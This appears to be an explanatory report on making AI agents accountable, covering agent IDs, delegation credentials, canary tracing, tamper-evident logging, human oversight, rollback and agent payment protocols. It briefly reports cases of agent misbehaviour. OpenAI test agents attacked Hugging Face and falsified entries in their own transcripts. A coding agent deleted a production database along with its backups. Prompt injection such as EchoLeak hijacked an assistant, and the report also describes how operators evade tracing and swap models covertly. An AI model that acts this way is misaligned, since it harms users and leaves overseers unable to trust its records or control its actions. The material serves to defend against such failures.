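Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes the check. Changing one character of the ID makes the check fail. The recipient also needs to know that the public key belongs to the deployer. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities vouch for websites' keys, and similar bodies could do the same for deployers.

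Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an ID and a defence against each:

- **Tampering.** An attacker changes the ID on its way to the recipient, for example by deleting a past incident. The encrypted connections that secure websites already use can detect such changes.
- **ID spoofing.** An attacker invents an ID and claims that a reputable deployer issued it. The deployer's signature prevents this, because the attacker does not have the private key.
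- **Instance spoofing.** An attacker copies a genuine ID and presents it with a different agent. The deployer's signature is still valid, so the ID also has to be tied to a particular output.

An existing standard, C2PA, ties information about the origin of an image or other content to the content itself, and something similar is possible for web requests. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a draft standard in which an agent signs each request with its own private key. The signature covers the web address, the time and a number that the agent uses only once. A thief who copied the signature from one flight purchase could not reuse it for another, but could sign new purchases after stealing the key itself.

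These defences show who issued an ID and which agent it belongs to, but the information in it can still be wrong. A deployer might link to an outdated document. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card. Chan and colleagues also warn that investigators who trust IDs too much could accuse an innocent user whose ID an attacker had copied. They recommend that an ID not be the only evidence in an investigation.

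### Linking an agent to a person

An agent has no legal standing, so a traveller who wants a refund, or a victim who wants damages, needs to find a person or company to claim from. In their infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues define identity binding as confirming someone's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which the authorities can trace to the driver but most people cannot.

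A trusted intermediary could play the same role for agents. It would check the traveller's identity and keep a record of the name, while the booking site would learn only that the agent was acting for a real person. If the agent caused harm, the site could ask the intermediary to reveal the name or otherwise use it, much as internet providers can give investigators information about a customer. Chan and colleagues leave open who could make such a request and on what grounds. The traveller would not necessarily be responsible for everything the agent did, since an employer or a manager who reviewed its actions might share the blame.

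Certification adds claims about the agent itself. A user, a deployer or an outside auditor could certify which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without approval or whether it deletes card details after a purchase. The infrastructure has to let others verify these claims, match them to the right instance and learn when the certifier has withdrawn them.

Some claims about an agent are much easier to certify than others. An auditor could confirm that an agent has no access to a payment tool by inspecting its settings. To certify that nobody has hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, the auditor might have to read its whole interaction history, which would expose the user's private business. The certificate could also be out of date as soon as the agent opened another web page. Researchers do not yet have reliable methods for certifying broader promises about future behaviour,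 and Chan and colleagues worry that certificates could create a false sense of security.

### Passing authority to an agent

A booking site can know who an agent's user is without knowing what the user has allowed the agent to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is about to do. They propose a delegation credential, a signed document that contains the agent's ID, its permissions and their limits, and information about the user.

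Their design builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about the user's identity. Reusing these protocols makes adoption easier because many websites already support them.

The flight purchase shows what the credential adds. The traveller could put a card number in the agent's instructions and tell it to spend no more than $400, but the agent might exceed that limit by mistake or because it followed a criminal's hidden instructions. South and colleagues propose that the booking service store the card and enforce the limit instead. The service would then refuse a $450 ticket, regardless of why the agent tried to buy it.

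A credential can also describe an agent's limitations to a service. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text. It logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary password and recommends a diagnosis without seeing a video in the patient's file. If the agent had used a credential that listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

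Delegation becomes harder when an agent passes work to other agents. Suppose the travel agent hires a booking agent, which hires a payment agent. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one that hired it:

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

Here P₁ is the set of actions the traveller allows the travel agent to take, P₂ is what the travel agent allows the booking agent to do, and P₃ is what the booking agent allows the payment agent to do. If P₁ contains only purchases up to $400, no agent further down the chain should be able to spend $500.

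OAuth works well for the first step in a chain of delegation. One proposed extension lets a token name both the traveller and the travel agent, so that a service can distinguish between them. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth is inadequate for later steps because no widely used token carries a verifiable record of every step, and services lack a common vocabulary for comparing permissions. One company's permission to "book" might include payment, while another's might cover only a reservation. Software therefore cannot check that each step has narrowed the agent's authority.

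By the third or fourth step, no protocol in use could prove which person had authorised which agent to do what. Companies also keep their logs in incompatible formats, so an investigator might not be able to reconstruct the chain. If the payment agent bought the wrong ticket, the traveller, the airline and three deployers could all deny approving it.

### From a reported scam to a deployer

In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues describe how a regulator could use an identifier and an agent card together. Suppose several people report that an AI agent sold them a fake investment. The record of each payment contains the agent's identifier, which the regulator matches to an agent card. The card names the deployer, and the regulator asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. If the agent is also bound to a legal identity, the authorities could then seek the user's name.

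The ID paper describes a more complicated case, in which one agent creates several others, possibly at different deployers, and has them make scam phone calls. The phone company records the ID behind each call. Each ID links back to the agent that created the caller, so the police can work with the deployers to find the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues note that the police could also trace the calls through internet providers, so IDs might only speed up an investigation that could succeed without them.

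Scammers have good reason to avoid IDs. They could choose a deployer that does not issue IDs, run a model on their own computer or borrow someone else's ID. A phone company could refuse agents without IDs, but it would first have to recognise them as agents. IDs are therefore likely to work best when a legitimate deployer's agent goes wrong by accident.

Loss of oversight falls between the two cases. OpenAI would have had no reason to hide its ownership of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But it was testing them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from outside systems, so it might not have thought to give them IDs that outsiders could read. A rule that covered only commercial products would not cover agents still being tested.

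### Tracing an agent that has no ID

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that nobody has registered. It depends on agents sending what they read to a model on a vendor's servers, as many do. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The vendor has records of its customers' accounts and sessions but doesn't know which session caused the harm.

An authorised investigator could link an agent to a customer's account with a canary, a distinctive signal in something the agent will read, such as an invented reference code in a reply to a scammer's message. The investigator notes when the agent read the code and asks vendors to search their logs for it around that time. A vendor that finds the code can identify the account and warn or suspend the customer. In July, Hugging Face could in principle have planted a code in a file that the attackers were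 reading and asked the major AI companies to look for it.

In the experiments, an exact search found every code the researchers planted in conversations and in server responses during hacking challenges, as long as nothing altered the text beforehand. Ordinary processing sometimes alters it, for instance when software summarises a web page before passing it to the model.

For such cases, and for operators who try to remove the codes, Chocron and colleagues use signals in the meaning or style of the content. In a phone call, these could be the caller's mood and the way the caller frames a topic. Many calls involve an angry caller, but far fewer have the same five characteristics at once. The investigator picks a secret combination, and the vendor uses a classifier to look for sessions with enough of those characteristics.

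The researchers tested this on computer-generated conversations, real web pages and an agent that solved hacking challenges. With five signals per session, the results were:

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 3.6% |

False matches are a serious limitation. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were in progress at the time, a 1.5% error rate would put about 150 of them on the vendor's list. A stricter search with nine signals reduced that rate to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but found only 79% of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore present the result as a ranked list of candidates for people to review. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

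Operators who knew about the method could lower the detection rate, in some settings by a lot, by altering what their agents read. This tended to make the agents worse at their tasks, although the researchers did not measure the exact trade-off at the settings in the table. The method also fails if the operator runs the model on private hardware, and it depends on vendors keeping logs and answering requests honestly. Within those limits, it complements IDs well because it can reach some people who would never use one.

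### Standards in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the problem in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST invited comments until April 2 on how to identify agents, control and audit what they do, and limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. The project should eventually produce a practical guide with examples that NIST has built from commercially available technology, according to the plan quoted in Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. Such a guide could help companies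 that already want to identify their agents, but it would not require anyone to do so.

Other proposals extend protocols that websites already use. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) sketches an extension that would represent an agent's identity and the chain of delegation behind it. Such drafts matter only if many services adopt the same one.

Otsuka and colleagues surveyed about 80 sources in April and found no standard that covered an agent's identity from its creation to the end of its work. The best-developed part is authentication, or proving which program is making a request. The SPIFFE standard gives each running program a short-lived certificate after checking where and how it is running, and the payments company Block already uses it as part of a larger system. But SPIFFE does not determine what the program may do. A more ambitious draft would combine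 it with OAuth and link each agent to its owner, but in April its security section was still only a placeholder.

Two popular protocols for agents leave much of the problem unsolved. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets an operator publish an "Agent Card" with the agent's name, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, but no outside party checks whether it is accurate. Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, an agent that has logged in to a server can generally use every tool there. An agent that needs only to look up fares may also be able to buy tickets.

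Otsuka and colleagues identify five gaps:

- Nobody can verify an agent's intentions.
- Nobody can reliably trace authority through a chain of agents.
- A valid credential does not reveal that an attacker has hijacked or copied the agent.
- Organisations set rules for agents that they cannot see, and strict rules can drive unregistered agents further out of sight.
- Constant verification may cost too much when there are very many agents.

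They conclude that more engineering alone will not close these gaps. This is convincing for intentions, which no signature can reveal, but less so for delegation, where much of the difficulty seems to be getting companies to agree on a format and a vocabulary.

Many companies have not taken even the simplest steps, such as giving agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations did so. The rest ran agents on shared API keys or on people's credentials. If ten agents share a key, even a perfect record of its use will not show which of them deleted a database.

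### What a valid ID cannot show

An ID can help someone find the people behind an agent, but it cannot show that the agent will behave well. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a genuine key, which the hosting company's system accepted, and a signed ID would have passed the same kind of check.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its ID stays the same. If the traveller's agent reads a malicious web page and starts working for a criminal, its signature, certificates and permissions remain valid. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so even a thorough check at registration cannot establish what the agent will do later.

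*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate deception, in which an operator registers an agent, builds a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. The paper proposes tying the agent's identity to a fingerprint of the model and to measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, so that a swap would cause a mismatch. This could catch a crude substitution. But an honest agent's behaviour also changes when it gets a new task or new instructions, so the check would need to tolerate some variation, and a careful attacker could try to stay within it.

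## What can monitoring and logs show, and can an agent's actions be undone?

An agent's ID can lead an investigator to the company that runs it, but it doesn't show what the agent did or why. To find that out, a deployer can monitor the agent while it works, keep an activity log, or do both. Real-time monitoring can check and block actions without storing anything, while a log keeps a record for later but can't block anything by itself. In their visibility paper, Chan and colleagues compare monitoring without logs to a messaging app's filter, which can delete an abusive message instantly even if the company keeps no copies of chats. In 2024, some cloud providers were already selling language models to business customers with monitoring for abuse and no lasting logs.

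### What monitoring can catch

Software usually does the monitoring, because agents act too quickly and too often for people to check everything. It has to decide at once, so it works best on problems that are recognisable from one action or a short series. A monitor can enforce clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on using certain tools or emailing passwords. It can also flag unusual behaviour that breaks no rule, as when an agent that normally spends $400 a month tries to spend $4,000 in an hour.

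Chan and colleagues would also flag agents that gain a lot of influence, for example by using large amounts of computing power or running many other agents, because their failures could do more damage. The deployer could pause such an agent until its user confirms the activity, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

Some problems are visible only across many agents. It is ordinary for one shop's agent to raise a price, but if the agents of ten competing shops keep raising prices together, they may be colluding. A monitor could measure how closely the price changes match and use agent identifiers to identify which agents had dealt with each other. A match would only be a reason to investigate, since the shops' costs might have risen at the same time.

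The ten shops may also use different deployers, each of which sees only its own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

### Harm that shows up only in the records

A monitor would probably miss bias in the visibility paper's hiring agent, because each rejection might look reasonable. Suppose the agent advances 30% of applicants from one group but only 27% of equally qualified applicants from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator would need roughly this many records from each group:

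n ≈ 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / (0.30 − 0.27)² ≈ 3,500

The percentages are invented, but a company with a few hundred applicants a year would need decades to collect that many records. An investigator would have to combine logs from many employers that use the same agent. The logs would also need to show, or link to, each applicant's group, which is sensitive information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this year's amendments to the EU's AI Act extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias.

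Logs can also help with harm that builds up over many steps. If one agent passes a wrong date to a second, which passes it to a third, each may follow its instructions correctly. An investigator who combines their logs can trace the error to its source.

### A log of one bad purchase

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that deployers store all inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffolding. These include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, web pages and other outside information, the model's written reasoning and its actions. The paper also recommends labelling each entry with the time and with identifiers for the session and the part of the system that produced it.

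Below is a shortened, invented log for a flight-buying agent that overspends.

| Time | Entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | User's request: Friday flight to Chicago, under $400 | What did the traveller authorise? |
| 09:00:03 | Instance 7c41e9, with model version, scaffolding version and list of tools | Which agent acted, and what could it do? |
| 09:00:41 | Search result: fare of $372, bags extra | What did the agent know when it chose? |
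| 09:01:10 | Model's reasoning: the fare is within budget, and the user usually checks a bag | Why did it choose this ticket and add a bag? |
| 09:01:14 | Checkout page: total of $430, including $58 for the bag | Could the agent have noticed the problem? |
| 09:01:15 | Approval check: no approval needed below $500 | Why did nobody stop the payment? |
| 09:01:16 | Payment request: $430 | What did the agent do? |
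| 09:01:18 | Airline's confirmation: free cancellation for 24 hours | Can the traveller still undo it? |

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups, and this purchase involved all three. System factors come from how people built and configured the agent. Here, the deployer set the approval threshold at $500 regardless of the traveller's limit. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information. In this case, the site added a bag fee only at checkout. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. The agent made one when it compared the basic fare with the budget and did not check the total. "Cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

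The three causes also have different remedies. The deployer could tie the approval threshold to the user's limit, the site could show the full price earlier, and the developer could train the agent to check totals. If the log had recorded only the payment, the traveller would know that the agent had overspent but not which remedy to ask for. The reasoning entry is useful but not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

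Investigators need some information that an activity log does not contain. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. Conversation logs would have shown the flattery but not the changes, so Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record what they change in each version. Investigators may also need details of the agent's tools. For example, screenshots of a browsing session may not show that the user had agreed to a website's data collection in an earlier session.

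In the EchoLeak case, security researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, they would need the logs, the model's reasoning and documentation of the defences.

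### Who keeps the log, and for how long?

The deployer can keep the fullest log of any one agent, but a service provider receives requests from many deployers' agents. A booking site might therefore be the first to notice that its bag fee was causing agents from several companies to overspend. Its records could also be used to check the account of a deployer that had reason to hide a mistake.

Some logs need more detail than others. Chan and colleagues describe a range from occasional samples or brief summaries to a complete record, which a regulator might require where an agent could do serious harm. Complete records cost more to store and analyse, and they reveal more about users.

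Retention periods involve a similar compromise. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that deployers can extend for an investigation, with longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases from a user's account.

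Thirty days of logs would probably be enough for the $430 ticket, since the traveller would see the charge on a card statement. That would be far too short for the hiring agent, whose bias might emerge only after years, perhaps after the company had replaced it with a newer agent that inherited its memory. Keeping every interview for that long would be hard to justify, but an employer could delete the interviews and keep only applicants' qualifications, groups and results.

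Logs also need protection against later changes. One common method uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different code. In a tamper-evident log, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

codeₙ = Hash(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone later changed the payment from $430 to $390, the code for that entry and every code after it would no longer match. A deployer could recalculate all the codes, so an outsider, such as an auditor, needs to hold a copy of a recent one. The method doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start or events that nobody recorded. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts in July, which is a good reason to run the logging software where the agent cannot alter it.

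### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to retain the logs they control. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a minimum retention period of six months unless another law provides otherwise.

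None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields affected. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

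The hiring agent would fall under these rules, although six months of logs might not be enough to reveal its bias. A flight-buying agent probably would not fall under them, because shopping is not a high-risk use under the Act. The strictest logging duties therefore apply to many of the systems that worry FATE researchers, while companies largely decide for themselves how to log ordinary purchases.

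### Reporting incidents

A log helps the wider public only if someone reports what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues suggest that each report include the exact version of the system, a description of its tools, links to public documentation, and any parts of the log that are not sensitive. Investigators could then request the rest.

Existing public databases contain much less. The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect cases from news articles, so they rarely include logs. Without logs, different causes can be hard to tell apart. For example, two self-driving cars of the same model may crash and cause similar injuries, one because it braked unexpectedly and the other because it misread a stop sign. A database that records only the collision and the injuries would put both crashes in the same category, even though engineers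 would have to fix different faults.

Other industries offer some evidence that reporting works. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, cite research that credits accident investigations with sharply reducing transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. In health care, reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective action. They also note that the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asked companies to analyse the root causes of these incidents, but when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not said how to do this analysis or what information to use.

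Agents could report incidents themselves. In their infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues note that this could help with agents that people run on their own computers, which no deployer monitors. If such an agent sends malicious code to a shop's agent, the shop's agent might be the only one able to report it. But agents could also produce large numbers of convincing false reports, which an attacker could use to distract a regulator from a real incident. The paper suggests requiring reporters to prove their identity. It also recommends considering confidential reporting, which aviation uses to make companies less afraid of admitting mistakes.

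### How well do people supervise agents?

When a monitor flags an action, someone still has to decide whether to allow it. That may be the user, a manager or a second AI system that the deployer trusts. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or hard to understand, and tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied how experienced users supervise agents. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 software developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents at least several times a week, about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. The paper identifies four kinds of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching the agent work and reviewing the result.

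The developers rarely watched agents as they worked, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small, quick tasks. Stepping in was also difficult. One participant found that an agent seldom recovered after a correction, so it was better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the finished work was the form of supervision they discussed most, but they often relied on shortcuts:

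- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for obvious problems.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Trusting an agent on unfamiliar work seems the riskiest of these, because people check the work least when they are least able to spot mistakes. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it looked right, but admitted that they couldn't judge Go code well. Several participants pointed out that relying on tests can be reasonable if the tests are good, but an agent that writes both the code and the tests may build the same misunderstanding into both.

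Unlike participants who took shortcuts, one approved every line of code because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Reviewing could be tedious because an agent that fixed one error might change other parts of the code, and the developer then had to check everything again.

The study is limited because twelve of its 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and because nobody measured how many errors the shortcuts let through. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often than new users suggests some people do watch. Dhanorkar and colleagues think less experienced users would have more trouble. This is plausible for complex work but less so for simple tasks, since a traveller can check the price of a ticket far more easily than a developer can check a thousand lines of code.

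These findings matter for the design of approval steps. If the flight-buying agent asked permission for every search and click, the traveller would soon approve requests without reading them. A single request before payment, showing the date, total price and refund terms, would take a few seconds to check and would have prevented the $430 purchase. The AI Act's postponed rules require human oversight of high-risk systems, including a way to stop them. But a stop button is of little use if the person responsible isn't watching, as is the case with most of these developers.

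### Undoing an agent's actions

Chan and colleagues use the term "rollback" for voiding or undoing an agent's actions. It requires a way to reverse an action and a way for someone to request the reversal. Rollback is easiest in a computer system that saves earlier versions of its data, because an administrator can restore one. But the backups must be out of the agent's reach. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also destroyed its backups.

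Outside such a system, undoing an action often depends on catching it quickly. The traveller in the sample log can cancel the ticket for free within 24 hours. If nobody notices the extra $30 until the card statement arrives, the log will still show how the mistake happened, but the free cancellation period will have ended. An alert after each purchase would therefore make the rollback much more useful.

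Undoing one action can also require undoing others. If the agent booked a hotel and moved a meeting after buying the ticket, cancelling only the flight would leave the traveller with a room in Chicago and a meeting at the wrong time. A log that records which actions depended on the ticket would let software or a person undo them too.

Some actions cannot be undone. A user can change a password that an agent has leaked, but cannot make a stranger forget a medical diagnosis. Nor can anyone undo an injury caused by a robot under an agent's control. For physical harm, Chan and colleagues suggest preventing the action or compensating the victim. It makes sense to let an agent freely take actions with minor, reversible consequences and to require approval for those with serious or permanent ones.

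Rollbacks could also make people careless. If a traveller can always get a refund, they have less reason to supervise the agent, and the developer has less reason to make it reliable. The airline or payment firm that handles the refunds would bear the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest making rollbacks part of an insurance policy, with the user paying a premium or a share of each loss. Two users could also agree in advance to reverse a deal between their agents if a neutral party finds that one agent manipulated the other.

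The 2026 Singapore Consensus found that tools for detecting and remedying harm still lag behind those for identifying agents. Reid and colleagues describe three settings that help explain why. A company that runs all the agents can stop them and reverse their work by itself. Companies that share a marketplace have to agree on rules for doing so. On the open internet, no central authority can impose such rules, so a traveller whose agent has paid a fake shop has to hope that a bank can still recover the money.

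## How do payment networks verify agents?

An agent that buys a flight exactly as its user asked can look like a criminal's bot to a fraud system. These systems flag behaviour that is unusual for a customer, and agents behave that way all the time. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, without the usual signs of a person using the website, which might seem suspicious but is routine for an agent.

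An airline loses a sale if its fraud system blocks the agent, but if it lets in everything that identifies itself as an agent, criminals will disguise their bots as agents. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their IP address and by a line of text that the software sends to identify itself. Both are easy to fake, as Lohe and Allen note in *Securing agentic commerce*, an article for the internet company Cloudflare.

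Payment companies are therefore building **know-your-agent schemes**, which let a payment firm or merchant verify an agent's identity and its authority to pay. The name comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks run on people opening accounts. When Visa (2025) launched its scheme, it cited a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American retail websites over the previous year. Visa also pointed out that merchants were finding it harder to see who the customer behind an agent was, which affects marketing as much as fraud prevention.

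Visa's scheme helps a shop recognise the agent, Mastercard's also limits what the agent can pay with, and Google's records what the user authorised. An agent could use more than one of them for the same purchase.

### Visa's signed web requests

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, and published it in October 2025. An agent's developer registers the agent with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests to merchants with its private key, following RFC 9421, a standard for signing web messages. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant's main task is to check this signature.

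When the flight-buying agent opens a page on the airline's site, its request includes the time, the identity of its key, a number that it uses only once, and a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying. Many merchants leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare, which takes seven steps:

1. Confirm that the request contains a signature and a description of what the signature covers.
2. Find the agent's public key in the directory.
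3. Confirm that the signature has not expired.
4. Confirm that nobody has recently used the same one-time number.
5. Confirm that the tag is a valid one for browsing or paying.
6. Rebuild the text that the agent should have signed.
7. Use the public key to check the signature against that text.

In Lohe and Allen's example, a signature is valid for an hour, and the one-time number stops a thief from reusing it during that hour. Visa's guide for programmers, *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), also limits each signature to one page of one website, so a signature for the airline's checkout would not work at a jeweller's.

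With the traveller's consent, the agent can also pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number or a reference to a card the airline has on file. The airline can then recognise a returning customer and fill in parts of the checkout form.

Cloudflare planned to offer merchants a rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. Merchants who used the rule would depend on the networks to register only trustworthy agents. Visa's launch statement calls the registered agents "approved" without giving the criteria for approval.

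None of the seven steps checks the price against the traveller's budget. The tag shows the airline that the agent intends to pay, but not that the traveller agreed to pay $430. Visa's guide nevertheless claims that a merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". A valid signature seems to support that claim only as far as Visa and the agent's developer have confirmed the permission themselves.

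### Mastercard's limited tokens

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. Developers register their agents through Agent Sign-Up, according to Banking Exchange's *Citi & U.S. Bank to Pilot Mastercard’s AI Payments Service*. Merchants can then recognise the agents by their signed web requests, as in Visa's scheme, and Cloudflare runs the same seven checks for both networks.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also includes Agentic Tokens. These build on the technology behind its mobile payments, according to American Banker's *How agentic commerce redefines AI's role in payments*. A **payment token** is a substitute for a card number. When someone adds a card to a phone, the phone stores a token. At the till, the shop sends the token to the card network, which checks that the phone is allowed to use it, looks up the real card number and asks the customer's bank to approve the payment. A thief who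 copies the token cannot use it from another device, and the bank can cancel it without replacing the card.

An agent can pay in much the same way. The traveller links a card, the registered agent gets a token, and the airline charges the token. The agent never holds the card number, so hidden instructions on a web page cannot make it reveal the number. The network can also tell that an agent is paying, and it can refuse a payment that exceeds the token's limits, even if the agent has a convincing reason for it. But a spending limit doesn't stop the agent from buying an unwanted $380 ticket to Cleveland if the price is within the limit.

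### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, deals with this problem more directly. It uses **mandates**, which are digitally signed records of what a person or firm has authorised an agent to do. The first version covered purchases that the user approves at the time. In April 2026 Google released a second version that also lets agents buy things while the user is away, such as concert tickets that have just gone on sale.

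AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the rules. A mandate can either set conditions for a future purchase (an open mandate) or approve one particular purchase (a closed mandate). Suppose the traveller tells the agent to buy a Friday flight to Chicago for under $400 and then goes to bed.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate describes the flight, and the Payment Mandate sets the $400 limit and names the card. Both contain the agent's public key and should expire soon.
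2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the traveller's wallet app, displays these conditions. The traveller approves them, and the app adds the traveller's signature.
3. The agent finds a flight. The airline sends it a signed checkout that lists the ticket and the total price of $372.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the airline's checkout, the kind of short code that also protects activity logs, so nobody can use the mandates to buy a different ticket.
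5. The agent sends both versions of the Payment Mandate to the wallet company. The company confirms that $372 is within the limit and returns a payment credential for this purchase only.
6. The agent gives the credential and both versions of the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline confirms that the flight meets the traveller's conditions and that the hash matches its own checkout.
7. The airline's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this purchase and takes the payment. The airline and the processor then issue receipts.

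The table lists the resulting records. AP2 lets one company play several of these roles, so a wallet company could also run the agent.

| Record | Signer | Checker | Who may be able to produce it in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, open | Traveller | Airline | Agent or airline |
| Checkout Mandate, closed | Agent | Airline | Agent or airline |
| Payment Mandate, open | Traveller | Wallet company and possibly the card network | Agent, wallet company, network or processor |
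| Payment Mandate, closed | Agent | Wallet company, processor and possibly the network | Agent, wallet company, network or processor |
| Checkout receipt | Airline | Whoever reviews the dispute | Agent or airline |
| Payment receipt | Processor | Whoever reviews the dispute | Agent, wallet company, network or processor |

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Every check has to run in ordinary, predictable code, and the trusted surface may not use a language model. The wallet company would therefore refuse the $430 purchase with the unexpected bag fee, whatever the agent had concluded about the traveller's wishes. The airline would also reject a ticket for the wrong Friday if the open mandate gave the right date. If the agent had misunderstood the date when drafting the mandate, the traveller would have to notice the mistake on the approval screen.

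The design also keeps some information from each company. The $400 limit is in the Payment Mandate, so the airline doesn't need to see it and can't raise the fare to match. The wallet company and the card network see the price and a hash of the checkout, but not the ticket itself. They might otherwise work out what the traveller bought by hashing likely purchases and looking for a match, so AP2 requires the airline to use a type of signature that comes out differently each time.

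One weakness of mandates is that AP2 lets a trusted agent provider sign them in place of the user. The record then shows only that the provider vouched for the user's consent. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out another weakness, which is that mandates control which purchase goes through but not how the agent chose it. A hijacked agent could still pick a poor flight that met every condition in the mandate.

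AP2 also has a weakness with repeated purchases. An agent must not present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, since it could otherwise buy several tickets on one approval. But AP2 relies on the agent, the one party it otherwise treats as untrusted, to follow this rule, so the wallet company would be wise to track used mandates as well. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which examined AP2 and three other protocols, concludes that security depends on whether the authorisation, the payment and the service match at every stage, and that checking each message separately does not establish this.

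AP2 doesn't yet cover cases where one agent passes its mandate to another, and it sets no rules on how long anyone must keep the records. It also doesn't change how card networks and banks process payments, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes. The traveller's bank could therefore still decline the $372 payment as suspicious after every mandate had passed its checks.

### Live payments and pilots in late 2026

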